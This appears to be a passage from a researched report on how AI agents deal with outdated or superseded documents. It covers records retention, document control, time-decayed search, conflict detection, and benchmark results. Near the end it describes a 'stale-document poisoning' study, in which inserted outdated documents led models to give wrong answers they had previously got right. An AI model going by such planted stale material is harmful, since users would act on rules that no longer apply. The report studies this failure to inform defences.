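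The questions are also ambiguous. Many drugs treat high blood pressure, for example, so a question that mentions only the illness does not identify one of them. Keyword search found the label counted as correct for 77.4% of questions, which by itself explains the two-stage score of 0.774. Some of the other results may have been labels for equally suitable drugs.

The security test has a milder version of this problem. A release note announces a fix that protects only people who install the new version. Someone still running lodash 4.17.11 needs the disclosure, and an agent that drops the disclosure as superseded loses the description of the risk.

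### Does the ceiling on accuracy hold?

Sometimes several chains of documents concern the same thing. An employee may ask to trade the same share in March and again in September, and each request may have its own approval and blackout. A program that sees only subjects and dates cannot always tell which chain a question is about. Bacellar's Proposition 2 sets a ceiling for such programs:

TCA ≤ φ × (the chance that the first search finds the anchor)

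Here φ = 1/κ, where κ, the scope-ambiguity ratio, is the number of documents on the subject divided by the number in the authority closure of the anchors. In the proof, however, κ is the number of chains. A program that cannot distinguish κ chains and has to pick one can be right at most 1/κ of the time in the worst case.

Those two numbers can differ. Suppose a shop has issued three returns policies, each superseding the one before, and the search finds the second. There are three documents on the subject and two in the closure, so κ = 3/2 and φ = 2/3. But there is only one chain, so a program that takes the newest policy is always right, and its accuracy of 1 exceeds the ceiling. The ratio equals the number of chains if all of them are equally long and the search finds only the first document of the right one, but real collections may not meet these conditions.

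Redefining κ as the number of chains would fix this example but not the proposition. Suppose there are two chains of two documents each, and the program may return five results. It can then return all four documents, which include the whole active frontier and a successor for each old document. By Bacellar's characterisation, TCA is therefore 1, although φ is 1/2. The ceiling applies only to programs that must choose a single chain. If a program returns everything, the model must choose between two unsuperseded documents and may rely on the wrong one.

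The practical advice holds despite these objections. When several chains share a subject, dates alone often cannot identify the right document, so the system needs information about which document replaced which. But the proposition does not reliably estimate how much accuracy an operator loses without that information.

### Exceptions, revivals and earlier dates

Bacellar's definitions give each document a single status, so they handle partial changes poorly. If the collection stores *Roe* as one document, the active frontier contains all of it or none of it, even though *Dobbs* left *Roe*'s procedural points in force.

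The frontier also leaves out a rule that comes back into force. In the trading benchmark's rules, an emergency exception supersedes a blackout for one employee, and a later revocation supersedes the exception. The blackout should then apply to the employee again. But the exception is still recorded as superseding the blackout, so the frontier contains only the revocation. Bacellar's software would refer this case for review, which is safe, even though the collection contains the document that answers the question.

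Questions about the past cause a similar error. For the coat bought on 28 June, the frontier contains only the shop's 60-day policy, although the 30-day policy controls that purchase. An operator can correct this by following a supersession link only when the replacement had taken effect for the date and case in question. This requires validity dates on the links as well as on the documents.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study of Korean rules that classify companies by size, provides some evidence for combining dates with links. One of its tests followed cross-references through the versions of a statute in force in each of 12 years. It found both required provisions, in the right version, every year. Following the same references through the current text found a quarter of the required provisions, and selecting by date alone found half. The test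 covered a single statute, and the program returned about 11.5 provisions on average to cover the two it needed. The search also found a provision, since deleted, that had limited the law's validity to ten years.

Another option is to check version and scope before ranking documents. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this for Chinese government documents. For each new document, a model extracts the issuer, dates, area of application and links to other versions, and people review the result. For each question, the system excludes documents that are out of force or apply to a different place or group. When a new document replaces an old one, the operator only has to update the link between them and doesn't need to recompute embeddings for the old text.

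On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, the system scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for Google's Gemini File Search without such rules. The two systems also used different models and indexes, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Eight of the Google service's answers scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. An error in a document's dates or scope can also make the filter exclude the document that governs the question. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude documents only when the system is confident in the extracted data, and otherwise use the data only to adjust the ranking.

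## Records retention and document control

The third remedy is to remove obsolete documents from the collection, whereas the methods so far leave them in and try to stop an agent from choosing them. A worker who assembles heart pumps should not have to decide which of two manuals is newer, because someone should already have removed the old one from the workbench. Records managers and quality managers already work this way, and much of their reasoning applies to agents.

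### The case for removal

An agent that finds two versions of a rule has to choose between them every time. If it chooses correctly 99% of the time, it still uses the wrong version in about ten of every thousand cases. Once the operator removes the old version, the agent can't retrieve it, regardless of which model it runs on or how someone words the question. A person who knows the subject makes the decision once, when the rule changes, so the model doesn't have to keep making it during other tasks.

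Removing an old rule also fails more safely than leaving it in place. If someone deletes the old rule and forgets to add the new one, the agent finds nothing and can ask for help, whereas it would follow the old rule if that were still there.

But nobody can remove a document before learning that it is obsolete. In the hotel example, the clerk entered the $150 limit 19 days after it took effect, and would have removed the $200 limit just as late.

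### Keeping a record and using a document

Retention rules determine how long an organisation keeps a record as evidence of what it did, while document control determines which version people may use for their work. A company that replaces its travel policy should stop using the old one at once, but may need to keep it for years.

ISO's quality standard for makers of medical devices, ISO 13485, has separate clauses for documents and records. RAPS's *Setting up a Quality Management System* shows that clause 4.2.4 covered records in the standard's 2003 edition but covers documents in the 2016 edition. An agent that finds advice about "clause 4.2.4" therefore needs to know which edition the advice refers to.

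ISO (2016) is the current first part of ISO 15489, the general standard for records management. The table of contents in the Australian adoption, Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017), lists four characteristics of an "authoritative record". It is authentic (what it purports to be), reliable (an accurate account), intact, and useable (people can find and read it). "Authoritative" in this sense does not mean having the power to set a rule. A superseded policy can have all four characteristics and be excellent evidence, although nobody should follow it any more.

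The standard also covers metadata, the information about a record's context and history that people need to interpret it later. Without the dates and issuer of an old hotel notice, an auditor could not tell which bills it applied to.

### How a retention schedule works

A retention schedule groups records into series, such as all of an office's personnel correspondence, and sets a rule for each. The cutoff is when staff close a file so that its retention period can begin. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's manual, the default cutoff is the end of the fiscal year in which the record was created. A letter from November 2026 with a three-year retention period would reach its cutoff on 30 September 2027, and staff could destroy it three years later. Disposition is what happens to a record when the retention period ends, usually destruction or transfer to an archive.

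The US National Archives issues General Records Schedules for records that most federal agencies have. Item 030 of *General Records Schedule 5.7* (2022) covers policies on administrative matters such as payroll and procurement. Its instruction is "Destroy when superseded, obsolete, or no longer needed for business, whichever is later." Because of the words "whichever is later", an agency that replaces a policy in March but still has claims to settle under it can keep the old text until it has settled them. Software that acted on the word "superseded" alone would destroy the policy too early.

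Under the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.3* (2017), agencies destroy an employee's emergency contact details once they are superseded or obsolete, but keep emergency plans for three years after that point. An old phone number is rarely worth keeping, but an old evacuation plan may help explain why staff left by a certain door.

Agencies must follow these schedules, according to the eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009), but a lawsuit can interrupt them. An agency's lawyers may issue a legal hold, which suspends the destruction of records that could matter in the case. If the records are in a federal storage centre, the agency also asks the National Archives to "freeze" them, according to the Archives' *Federal Records Centers Program Freeze Process Overview / FAQ*. That guide cites section 1228.54 of the federal regulations for extending retention periods, but the rules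 on extensions are now in part 1226, so an agent that followed the citation would look in the wrong place.

A legal hold stops an organisation from destroying a document but doesn't authorise anyone to keep using it. An operator who suspends all deletion during a lawsuit, including from the agent's index, may preserve the evidence but also keep the agent following a rule that has ended. One complete copy stored where the agent doesn't ordinarily search is enough, unless the hold also covers the index itself.

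### Record copies and reference copies

Archivists distinguish the copy that serves as evidence from copies kept for convenience. The Society of American Archivists' entries define a *record copy* as the single copy that an organisation designates as official, and a *reference copy* as one that gives people easy access to the information.

An official record and its copies can be kept for very different lengths of time. Under *The General Records Schedules* (2017), the National Archives' compilation of the schedules at that date, agencies keep the official record of a payment for six years after the final payment and destroy other copies when business use ends.

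The passages in an agent's index are reference copies. An operator can delete them all without affecting the record copy, if one exists elsewhere. Small organisations may not have one. If the only surviving text of a policy is in the search index, deleting it also destroys the evidence.

The agent also creates records. If it approves a $190 hotel bill, the log of which policy version it relied on is evidence about the payment and should be kept as long as the payment record. That version of the policy should be kept just as long, since a log entry that points to "version 2" is of little use to an auditor who can't read it.

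### Document control rules in force in 2026

Document-control systems share a few basic steps. According to *Control of documents*, a list from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), organisations should approve documents before use, identify changes and the current version, control documents from outside, and prevent people from using obsolete ones by mistake. *Document Controls of Medical Device* (2025), a lecture from the University of Technology in Iraq, combines document control with retention. The manufacturer collects and destroys obsolete copies but keeps one for the lifetime of the device.

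In the United States, the rules for medical device makers changed on 2 February 2026. The old rules required them to promptly remove obsolete documents "from all points of use", according to a trade guide by MedDeviceGuide. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live* (2026) explains that the new regulation incorporates ISO 13485:2016. The standard's clause 4.2.4(h), which the software vendor Grand Avenue quotes, requires manufacturers to label obsolete documents and keep people from using them by mistake.

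Grand Avenue's software shows only documents with the status "Effective" in an ordinary search. Users can change the search settings to see older revisions, which carry a red banner warning that they are not the effective version. This design would suit an agent, with two changes. The warning has to be in the text the model receives, because the model may never see the banner. The operator should also decide when the agent can search older revisions, so that it does not widen its search whenever the first results are inadequate.

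The change in the American rules also shows why an identifier is not enough. The old and new regulations are both 21 CFR Part 820, so an agent can't tell them apart if its index stores only that identifier. The FDA also stopped using its old inspection technique and two related documents on the day of the change, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). If a manufacturer updated the regulation in its index but kept the old inspection guides, an agent could still prepare staff for the wrong kind of inspection.

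ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, on 16 September 2026, according to DQS's *ISO 9001 Revision 2026*. Companies certified under the 2015 edition have until 30 September 2029 to switch, according to ISO 9001 Checklist's timeline, so two companies can correctly follow different editions until then. A company that still holds a 2015 certificate should keep that edition in its agent's index. Clause 7.5.3 of the 2015 edition requires organisations to control access to documents, version changes, retention and disposition, according to ISO 9001 Expert's summary.

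A superseded text can still be legally binding. Reed Smith's *Say good bye to cGMPs and hello to ISO 13485* notes that the FDA's device regulation adopts definitions from clause 3 of ISO 9000:2015. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition. A manufacturer that replaced the old edition with the new one would remove the definitions that the regulation adopts. Similarly, the federal rules on records disposition still refer to the 2001 edition of ISO 15489. Whoever removes a document therefore has to check whether it still governs any of the organisation's work, which the publisher's catalogue does not show.

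### "Obsoletes" and "updates"

The header of a new document in the internet's RFC series can list the earlier RFCs that it "obsoletes" and those that it "updates". For example, the header of RFC 7322, *RFC Style Guide* (Flanagan and Ginoza, 2014), shows that it obsoletes RFC 2223 and was later updated by RFC 7997.

Software can remove an old document from the agent's index when a new one obsoletes it, or keep both and always retrieve them together when the new one updates it. The link between them has to work in both directions, because an agent may find the old document first. *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs* (Kuehlewind and Krishnan, 2023) describes how the older RFC gains an "Updated by" tag in its metadata when the new one appears, but a plain copy made before then won't have the tag.

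According to a draft memo by Wilde, an RFC that "obsoletes" another effectively replaces it in its entirety, but the meaning of "updates" is less clear. Kuehlewind and Krishnan found that authors use "updates" for several purposes, so a program can't determine from the tag alone whether the newer document changes a requirement or only adds an option. RFC 2223 describes both terms, but it is itself obsolete and its replacement does not repeat the descriptions, so an operator who deleted every obsoleted RFC would lose them.

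When one RFC "obsoletes" another, the old content isn't always wrong. In a mailing-list discussion called *"Obsoleting" a perfectly valid document*, someone revising RFC 7049 wanted to explain that the data format had not changed. Another participant replied that "Replaces" would often have been a more helpful word. A programmer whose software follows RFC 7049 should read the newer text but need not conclude that the software is out of date.

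Agents also need to check whether a document is a draft before treating it as a replacement for another. *RFC Style Guide* (Ginoza, Mahoney and Russo, 2025) is a draft successor to RFC 7322, and its header reads "Obsoletes: 7322 (if approved)". In the draft's XML file, that field contains only the number 7322. A program that relied on the field alone would mark RFC 7322 as obsolete before anyone had approved its replacement.

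### A working index and an archive

An agent that follows these practices has two collections. The working index contains the approved versions that apply now, and the agent searches it by default. The archive contains every approved version with its dates, and the agent searches it with as-of queries only when a question is about another date. Some agent memory systems instead keep revoked records in the same store and mark them, which relies more on the search or the model to handle them correctly.

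Each source in the working index needs a next review date and an owner, a person or office that can confirm whether the source still applies. The review date should prompt the owner to check the document, not trigger automatic deletion. An operator who removed everything older than five years would lose the schedule for grant records, which dates from September 2014 but is still listed as current in the National Archives' *Current GRS and Related FAQs*.

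Documents can also contain obsolete parts. The 2017 compilation of General Records Schedules includes many older schedules that the new ones had entirely replaced. A note on its second page explains this, but chunking separates the note from the obsolete instructions. The Fish and Wildlife Service's manual shows deleted text in strikethrough, but converting the page to plain text usually removes the strikethrough, so the deleted instructions look like the others. Someone has to remove such parts before indexing the file.

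Removing the original file from the index is not enough, because an agent's software makes copies of its content in several places.

| Copy | What to do when the source becomes obsolete |
|---|---|
| Chunks and their embeddings | Delete every entry with the source's identifier and version |
| Cached answers | Delete every answer that used the source |
| Summaries of several documents | Write them again from the current versions |
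| Notes in the agent's memory | Delete or correct those that came from the source |
| Text in a task already under way | Stop the task or make the agent search again before it acts |

The operator can find these copies only if the software attached the source's identifier to each one when making it. Summaries are the easiest to miss. A paragraph on "how we handle travel" may combine the hotel limit with rules from six other documents, under a title that mentions none of them. Without the identifiers, the operator can search for the old figure, but "$150" may also be the limit for something else.

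Copies outside the system are harder to control. In OpenRegulatory's *How to handle identification and validity of electronic controlled documents* (2025), a device company asks whether to mark PDFs sent out of its main repository as valid only on the day they are sent. An agent that later finds a marked copy in someone's email has a reason to check whether it is still current.

### One policy change from approval to re-indexing

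Suppose the company raises its hotel limit from $150 to $180 for stays from 1 September 2026. The $150 notice is version 2 and the new one is version 3.

| Date | What happens | Working index | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | The finance director approves version 3, and a clerk records its owner, start date and review date | Version 2 | Versions 1, 2 and 3 |
| 24 August | Software prepares the new chunks and lists every copy made from version 2 | Version 2 | Versions 1, 2 and 3 |
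| 1 September | Software switches the index to version 3 and clears or rewrites the listed copies | Version 3 | Versions 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 September | The clerk asks test questions and checks which version each answer used | Version 3 | Versions 1, 2 and 3 |

Version 3 enters the archive on the day it is approved, before it takes effect. If an employee asks on 20 August about a trip in October, the travel date is in the future, so the agent consults the archive and answers $180. With the working index alone, it would have answered $150. Archiving new versions first also prevents anyone from deleting the only copy of an old version by running the steps in the wrong order.

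The software prepares the new index separately and then switches to it in one step. Otherwise, an agent could briefly find no limit if version 2 were deleted before version 3 was added, or two limits if version 3 were added first. The clerk's test questions should include one that does not mention hotels, such as "What can I spend on a trip to Chicago?", because an agent might answer that kind of question from a forgotten summary.

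On 14 September, the agent receives a $170 bill for a stay on 28 August. The software reads the date of the stay and sends the query to the archive, which returns version 2, with its $150 limit. The agent refers the extra $20 to a manager. If it had searched only the working index, it would have approved the whole bill.

### Does removal destroy evidence?

One objection to removing old rules is that organisations still need them to settle late claims, answer auditors and defend past decisions in court. An agent could not handle the August bill without access to the $150 limit, and a company that had deleted every copy of the limit could not show that it had treated its employees fairly.

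An organization can take a document out of use without destroying it. The Ohio Department of Administrative Services' *Data Processing Policies* (2005) requires the office to keep data-processing policies until they are superseded, obsolete or replaced, and then transfer them to the State Archives, which may keep or destroy them. The people who run the systems no longer have the old policies in front of them, but a historian or a court may still be able to find them.

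An archive also needs to show which of its contents are still valid. The National Archives' *N1-064-87-001*, a schedule from 1987, now has a cover sheet listing which items agencies may and may not still use. The sheet is marked "Accurate as of 09/29/2025" and has a note to verify that the active items are still active. Another old schedule, the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, has a similar notice that names the item that replaced an old one. These notices help an agent that reaches either schedule through an old citation decide what to check or use next.

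The archive cannot keep everything forever. Under the federal rules, agencies may not keep records past a disposal deadline set by statute unless a court orders them to. Keeping records about individuals also raises privacy problems. A company can usually keep an old hotel policy indefinitely, but it may have to discard the bills that employees submitted under that policy.

The reply answers the objection about evidence, but it also limits the situations in which removal helps. Expense claims nearly always concern a past stay, so for weeks after a change the agent has to use the archive for many of its bills. It then depends on the archive's validity dates and on someone giving it the right date. Removal protects the agent much better in work where only current instructions matter, such as assembling a pump, cleaning a machine or telling a customer how to reset a password. An operator with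 both kinds of work needs the archive's dates to be as accurate as the working index.

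## The case for letting the model judge

Validity dates, citators and document control depend on someone recording what happened to a document. Supporters of the fourth remedy doubt that anyone will do this for more than a small share of what an agent reads. They would give a capable model the documents without these records and let it work out which one governs, much as a lawyer does with two statutes that don't refer to each other.

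### Most documents have no source record

Emails, meeting notes and web pages seldom state when they stop applying or what replaces them. Rajah, whose engine can store a valid period for each fact, observes that most prose gives no dates and few collections state periods of validity. The engine therefore treats a fact without a stated period as always valid, so filtering by valid time never excludes it. Software changelogs also omit some changes. Huwiler and colleagues report that VersionRAG correctly answered 60% of questions about unlisted changes, compared with 80% to 90% of questions about listed ones.

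Asking people to supply missing metadata has a poor record. In *Metacrap*, Doctorow (2001) argued that people who describe their own documents lie, skip the work or make careless mistakes. He gave the example of eBay, where sellers had good reason to spell their listings correctly, yet a search for "plam" found nine listings that misspelled "Palm Pilot".

This argument applies better to the open web than to a company's travel policy, because a finance department gains nothing by misdating its hotel notice and a clerk can keep up with a few dozen documents. Doctorow conceded that such data is useful for rough assumptions. He put more trust in what other people do with a document, such as linking to it, which is closer to a citator than to a model's judgment.

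Source records also go out of date, and a wrong record can be worse than no record. In Shah and colleagues' test, false index entries made models miss many replacements that they had caught from the texts alone.

### Replacement that nobody announces

A legislature can repeal a law without saying so, which lawyers call implied repeal. *Implied Repeal by Later Law* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) gives Minnesota's rule. A later law repeals an earlier one if it sets up an exclusive system for the earlier law's entire subject and the legislature meant it as a substitute. A law presented as a revision of all the laws on a subject also repeals the earlier laws on that subject. A general law presented as setting up a uniform, mandatory system repeals older local laws on the same class of subjects. Otherwise, the earlier law stands unless the two are irreconcilable.

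To check these conditions, a reader has to compare what the two laws cover, infer the purpose of the later one and decide whether both can apply. Dates alone can't settle that. Company rules raise similar questions. Suppose a 2019 memo lets staff in Oslo spend $220 a night, and a 2026 policy sets "one limit for all offices" of $180 without mentioning the memo. The memo's end date is blank and nothing links the two documents, but a model that reads both can tell that the policy rules out a separate limit for Oslo.

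A model that reads as a lawyer does would also keep many older rules that a "newest wins" policy would discard. According to Justia, the US Supreme Court held in *Posadas v. National City Bank* (1936) that a later statute does not replace an earlier one merely by covering the same subject. Courts should give effect to both if possible, and find a repeal only where the two conflict or the later one is plainly a substitute.

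### Judging when the question arrives

Many systems that build source records, including Zep and MemStrata, use a language model to extract them. The choice is then whether to ask a model when a document arrives or when a question does. Supporters of the fourth view prefer to wait for the question, because by then the agent knows which case it is dealing with and which date matters. A better model can also correct an older model's mistakes if the original text has been kept.

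Mem0, a company that sells memory for agents, moved in this direction in April 2026, when its software stopped updating and deleting stored facts and began only adding new ones. Previously, a model compared each new fact with the stored ones and then added, updated or deleted. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that this was slow and sometimes erased information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new version keeps both facts and, according to Mem0's documentation, relies on search to rank the current one higher.

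Mem0's score on questions about updated facts in LongMemEval rose from 79.5% to 93.6%, although the company changed its search method at the same time. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to ten million tokens, Mem0 scored 35.7% on resolving contradictions at one million tokens and 32.5% at ten million. Keeping both conflicting facts preserves the evidence, but the system still needs a way to choose between them.

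Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* argues more broadly that an agent that opens files when it needs them avoids a stale index and can use folder names, file names and timestamps as clues. Anthropic expects better models to need "progressively less human curation". It acknowledges that searching during a task is slower, and suggests that loading some material in advance may suit legal and financial work, where content changes less. A timestamp can be a poor clue to which rule is current, as when the shop re-imported its archive and its old returns policy got the newest date.

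### Ranking by similarity and age

The method that asks least of the language model is to have the search favour recent documents. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, define one common score as

score = s × 2^(−a/h)

where s is the document's similarity to the question, a is its age and h is the half-life, the time in which its freshness halves. Another version adds the two parts, as αs + (1 − α) × 2^(−a/h), where α sets the weight of similarity.

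Suppose a shopkeeper asks how long to keep sales receipts. The statute in force is three years old (1,095 days) and has a similarity of 0.90 to the question. A draft bill that would change the period is 30 days old and has a similarity of 0.80.

| Half-life | Statute's score | Draft's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Below 0.001 | 0.400 | Draft |
| 365 days | 0.113 | 0.756 | Draft |
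| 50 years | 0.863 | 0.799 | Statute |

The statute comes first only if the half-life exceeds about 17 years. But OpenClaw, an agent that Wei and colleagues cite, uses 30 days. In *Post-retrieval temporal decay*, a forum thread at the agent-software company LangChain, a developer describes using the table's three half-lives: 30 days for regulatory updates, 365 days for clinical guidelines and 50 years for basic science. With a 30-day half-life, a six-month-old regulation keeps less than 2% of its original score.

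The same preference helps with other questions. If the shopkeeper asks what the legislature is considering, the draft is the right source. If the newer document were an amendment already in force, the formula would put the right text first. The formula can't distinguish an amendment from a draft, because it uses only similarity and date.

The formula also doesn't make a rule expire. The ratio of two documents' scores depends on the difference between their ages, which is fixed, so their order for a given question never changes. The additive version can change the order, but for no legal reason. With α = 0.7 and a 30-day half-life, the draft scores 0.71 and the statute 0.63. Once the draft is more than 63 days old, the statute ranks first again, even if nothing has happened to either text.

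Operators can choose a half-life for each kind of document. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best decay rate ranged from zero for stable diagnoses to a high value for political events, and that simply preferring recent items did harm. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes a study of 17 clinical guidelines, which estimated that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and 50% after 5.8. A 5.8-year half-life would imply that only 65% were valid after 3.6 years, so exponential decay does not fit these estimates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) uses a more flexible curve, e^(−(a/τ)^κ), where a is age and the shelf life τ depends on the kind of fact. Setting κ to about 4 would fit both estimates. Even then, age cannot show which guidelines are still valid at 5.8 years.

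Applying the formula only to the top search results can also fail because the newest record may not be among them. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, searched a collection of 4,500 records for the newest record on each of five kinds of software vulnerability. The newest record was among the 50 most similar for only one of the five. Scoring the whole collection by similarity and age put it in the top ten for two of the five with the default settings, and for three with the best settings tried.

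### Putting dates in the prompt

An operator can rely more on the model's judgment if the prompt includes dates. The software adds a line above each passage giving its issuer and date, and puts today's date in the prompt because the model cannot get it from training. Xu's system also gives each passage's version and age and flags known conflicts. Rajah's large gain on questions about time came from adding validity periods to the prompt in this way.

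The line needs to show what kind of date it gives. Suppose a model sees "10 March 2026" above the notice of the $150 hotel limit and has to assess a bill for a stay on 20 March. If it mistakes the publication date for the start date, it applies the limit too early. A line reading "published 10 March, applies to stays from 1 April" prevents the mistake, but the start date can be added only if someone has found it or the passage includes it.

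### Detecting and resolving conflicts

A prompt can also tell the model to list conflicting statements before it answers, with their issuers and dates, and to explain whether each conflict comes from a change over time, a difference in scope or an error. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a trained alternative called ConflictRAG. A classifier finds contradictions and sorts them into factual, temporal and opinion conflicts. The system then resolves each type separately, ranking sources by cues in the text such as authority and recency. The sorting matters because both statements in a temporal conflict may be right, each for its own date.

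Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, intervene while the model writes. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Their method adjusts these scores:

1. The software shows the model one document at a time and asks whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", relative to "no", is the document's confidence q, between 0 and 1.
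2. For each new token, the model runs once with all the documents and once with each document alone. If a document makes the model strongly prefer a few tokens, it gets a high token confidence c, also between 0 and 1.
3. The software adds q and c, then picks the documents with the highest and lowest totals.
4. It adjusts the logits from the full set of documents, z_all, to favour the best document over the worst:

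z = z_all + (total_best − total_worst) × (z_best − z_worst)

For example, suppose that with the full set, the logits are 2.0 for "$150" and 2.1 for "$200", so the model would answer $200. The new hotel notice has the highest total, 1.5, and an irrelevant lunch menu has the lowest, 0.4. With the new notice alone, the logits are 4 for "$150" and 1 for "$200", and with the menu alone both are 1. The adjusted logit for "$150" is 2.0 + 1.1 × 3 = 5.3, while "$200" stays at 2.1, so the answer changes to $150. But if the old notice had scored 1.52, the method would have pushed the answer toward $200 just as strongly.

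Neither confidence measure accounts for whether a document is current, and the old notice contains enough information to answer the traveller's question. Li and colleagues tested the method on 568 questions about invented companies. Each question came with one correct document, one outdated document, one containing misinformation and two irrelevant ones, and only the date marked the outdated document as such. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 17.8% to 21.5%. In the paper's example, the question names the quarter it is about, so a document about an earlier quarter does not answer it, whereas a traveller who asks for the hotel limit does not name a period.

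Even with this improvement, nearly four in five answers are wrong. The method also takes more computation, because the model has to process every document separately for each token. With five documents per question, a run of the test on a smaller model took 20 minutes instead of 5.

### Searching for later versions

The most demanding method is to let the agent investigate. After finding a rule, the agent notes its title, issuer and number, searches for amendments or replacements, and opens the issuer's page. It then compares the versions and searches again if one refers to another. These extra searches can find a document that a search on the original question would never have retrieved.

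*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes two German cases that show what a search for amendments has to get right. In one, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. An agent with an old copy of the civil code would reject the objection, and a search for amendments would correct that mistake.

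In the other case, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful, because officers have only been able to order such samples themselves since 24 August 2017. An agent that searches for the latest version of the law will find a genuine official text and wrongly call the order lawful. It should search for the version in force on the day of the traffic stop.

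An agent that finds no later version of a source has little evidence that the source is current, unless it looked where the issuer would have published one. Successful searches often lead to a list of amendments or a table of replaced standards that somebody maintains. With search, the operator doesn't have to build these records, but the agent still depends on them.

### What the view has to show

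A model can judge only the documents it receives. In Bacellar's lodash example, the search missed the release note that settled the question, so the model's skill at comparing versions would not have helped. Supporters have to show that agents find such documents in ordinary work, including when the user doesn't know that anything has changed. For example, someone may ask whether a $190 hotel bill is within the limit without asking whether the notice is still current.

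The model also has to keep applying old rules that are still valid, so a fair test needs documents containing such rules, along with newer documents that change nothing relevant. Dates can also distort the model's judgment. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests for this by having a model choose between two equally relevant passages, then asking again with a 1980 date on the passage it chose and a 2025 date on the other. If the model consistently switches, the date has changed its judgment of relevance. A similar test could check whether official-sounding language sways the model more than the issuer's actual authority to set the rule.

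To justify doing without source records, supporters need to compare how the same model handles the same documents with and without the records. The records should have the gaps and errors of real ones, since perfect records would overstate how much records help. The test should also include cases that the documents cannot settle, such as two conflicting notices from the same office on the same day, because a model that always picks one would give the operator no sign that a person needs to decide.

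## Can models tell that a source is out of date?

Supporters of letting the model judge sources expect a capable model to notice when a document no longer applies and set it aside. Researchers have tested this in several ways since 2025, with results from nearly perfect to very poor. Much of the difference comes from which documents the model was given. A model given both versions of a rule can compare them, while one given only the old version has to remember the change from its training or guess from the date that the rule may have changed.

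### An old passage beside the new one

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. A language model turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one, and the researchers put 10,000 of these questions to three models. The prompt gave the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told the model to prioritize the most recent information. Another model graded each answer as correct, uncertain or harmful (wrong or misleading).

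The table compares two kinds of prompt, each with three passages. Both kinds include one passage with the current answer and one distractor, which covers a similar subject but does not answer the question. The third passage is either another distractor or an outdated passage. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
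|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The outdated passage made harmful answers three to five times as common. Distractors did much less damage. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by less than half a point.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, which it would not do if the models chose by date. When the prompt contained only the current passage and the outdated one, Llama 70B answered 90% of questions correctly with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen answered 42% correctly with the newer passage first and 70% with the older one first. Sorting passages from newest to oldest would therefore help Llama 70B and badly hurt Qwen.

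Ouyang and colleagues also measured whether each model could recognise the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated. When Llama 70B got both right, 4% of its answers were harmful. When it recognised the outdated passage but did not accept the other as current, 36% were harmful. Recognising an outdated source therefore does not help much if the model does not also accept a current one.

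Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They used FactConsolidation, the test with numbered facts that Reddy and Challaram had used for agent memory. For each of 74 questions, the model received four statements, including the newest version of the fact. In one condition, the other three were unrelated. In the other, two were unrelated and one was the obsolete version. The researchers told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

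Qwen2.5 7B and the newer Qwen3 14B both answered every question correctly when the obsolete statement was absent. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B when the statement was present. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

Those figures probably overstate the problem for real documents, because the test invents its updates. In one example, a statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one gives Thomas Kyd. The "stale" answer is actually true and appears many times in the model's training data. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. They also ran Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have hurt its performance.

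They also found that, on a set of 100 questions, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512 lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was in the prompt every time. Most of the errors were on questions with an obsolete version. Retrieving more passages to find the current rule can therefore make it harder for a small model to use that rule.

### An outdated document against a correct memory

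Retrieval can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. They first asked a model each question without any document and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then added one outdated document, consisting of a year and a short statement of the old recommendation, and counted how many of those questions the model now got wrong.

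With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. When Ahmed and colleagues added the instruction "if it [the document] conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the losses rose to 66% and 75%.

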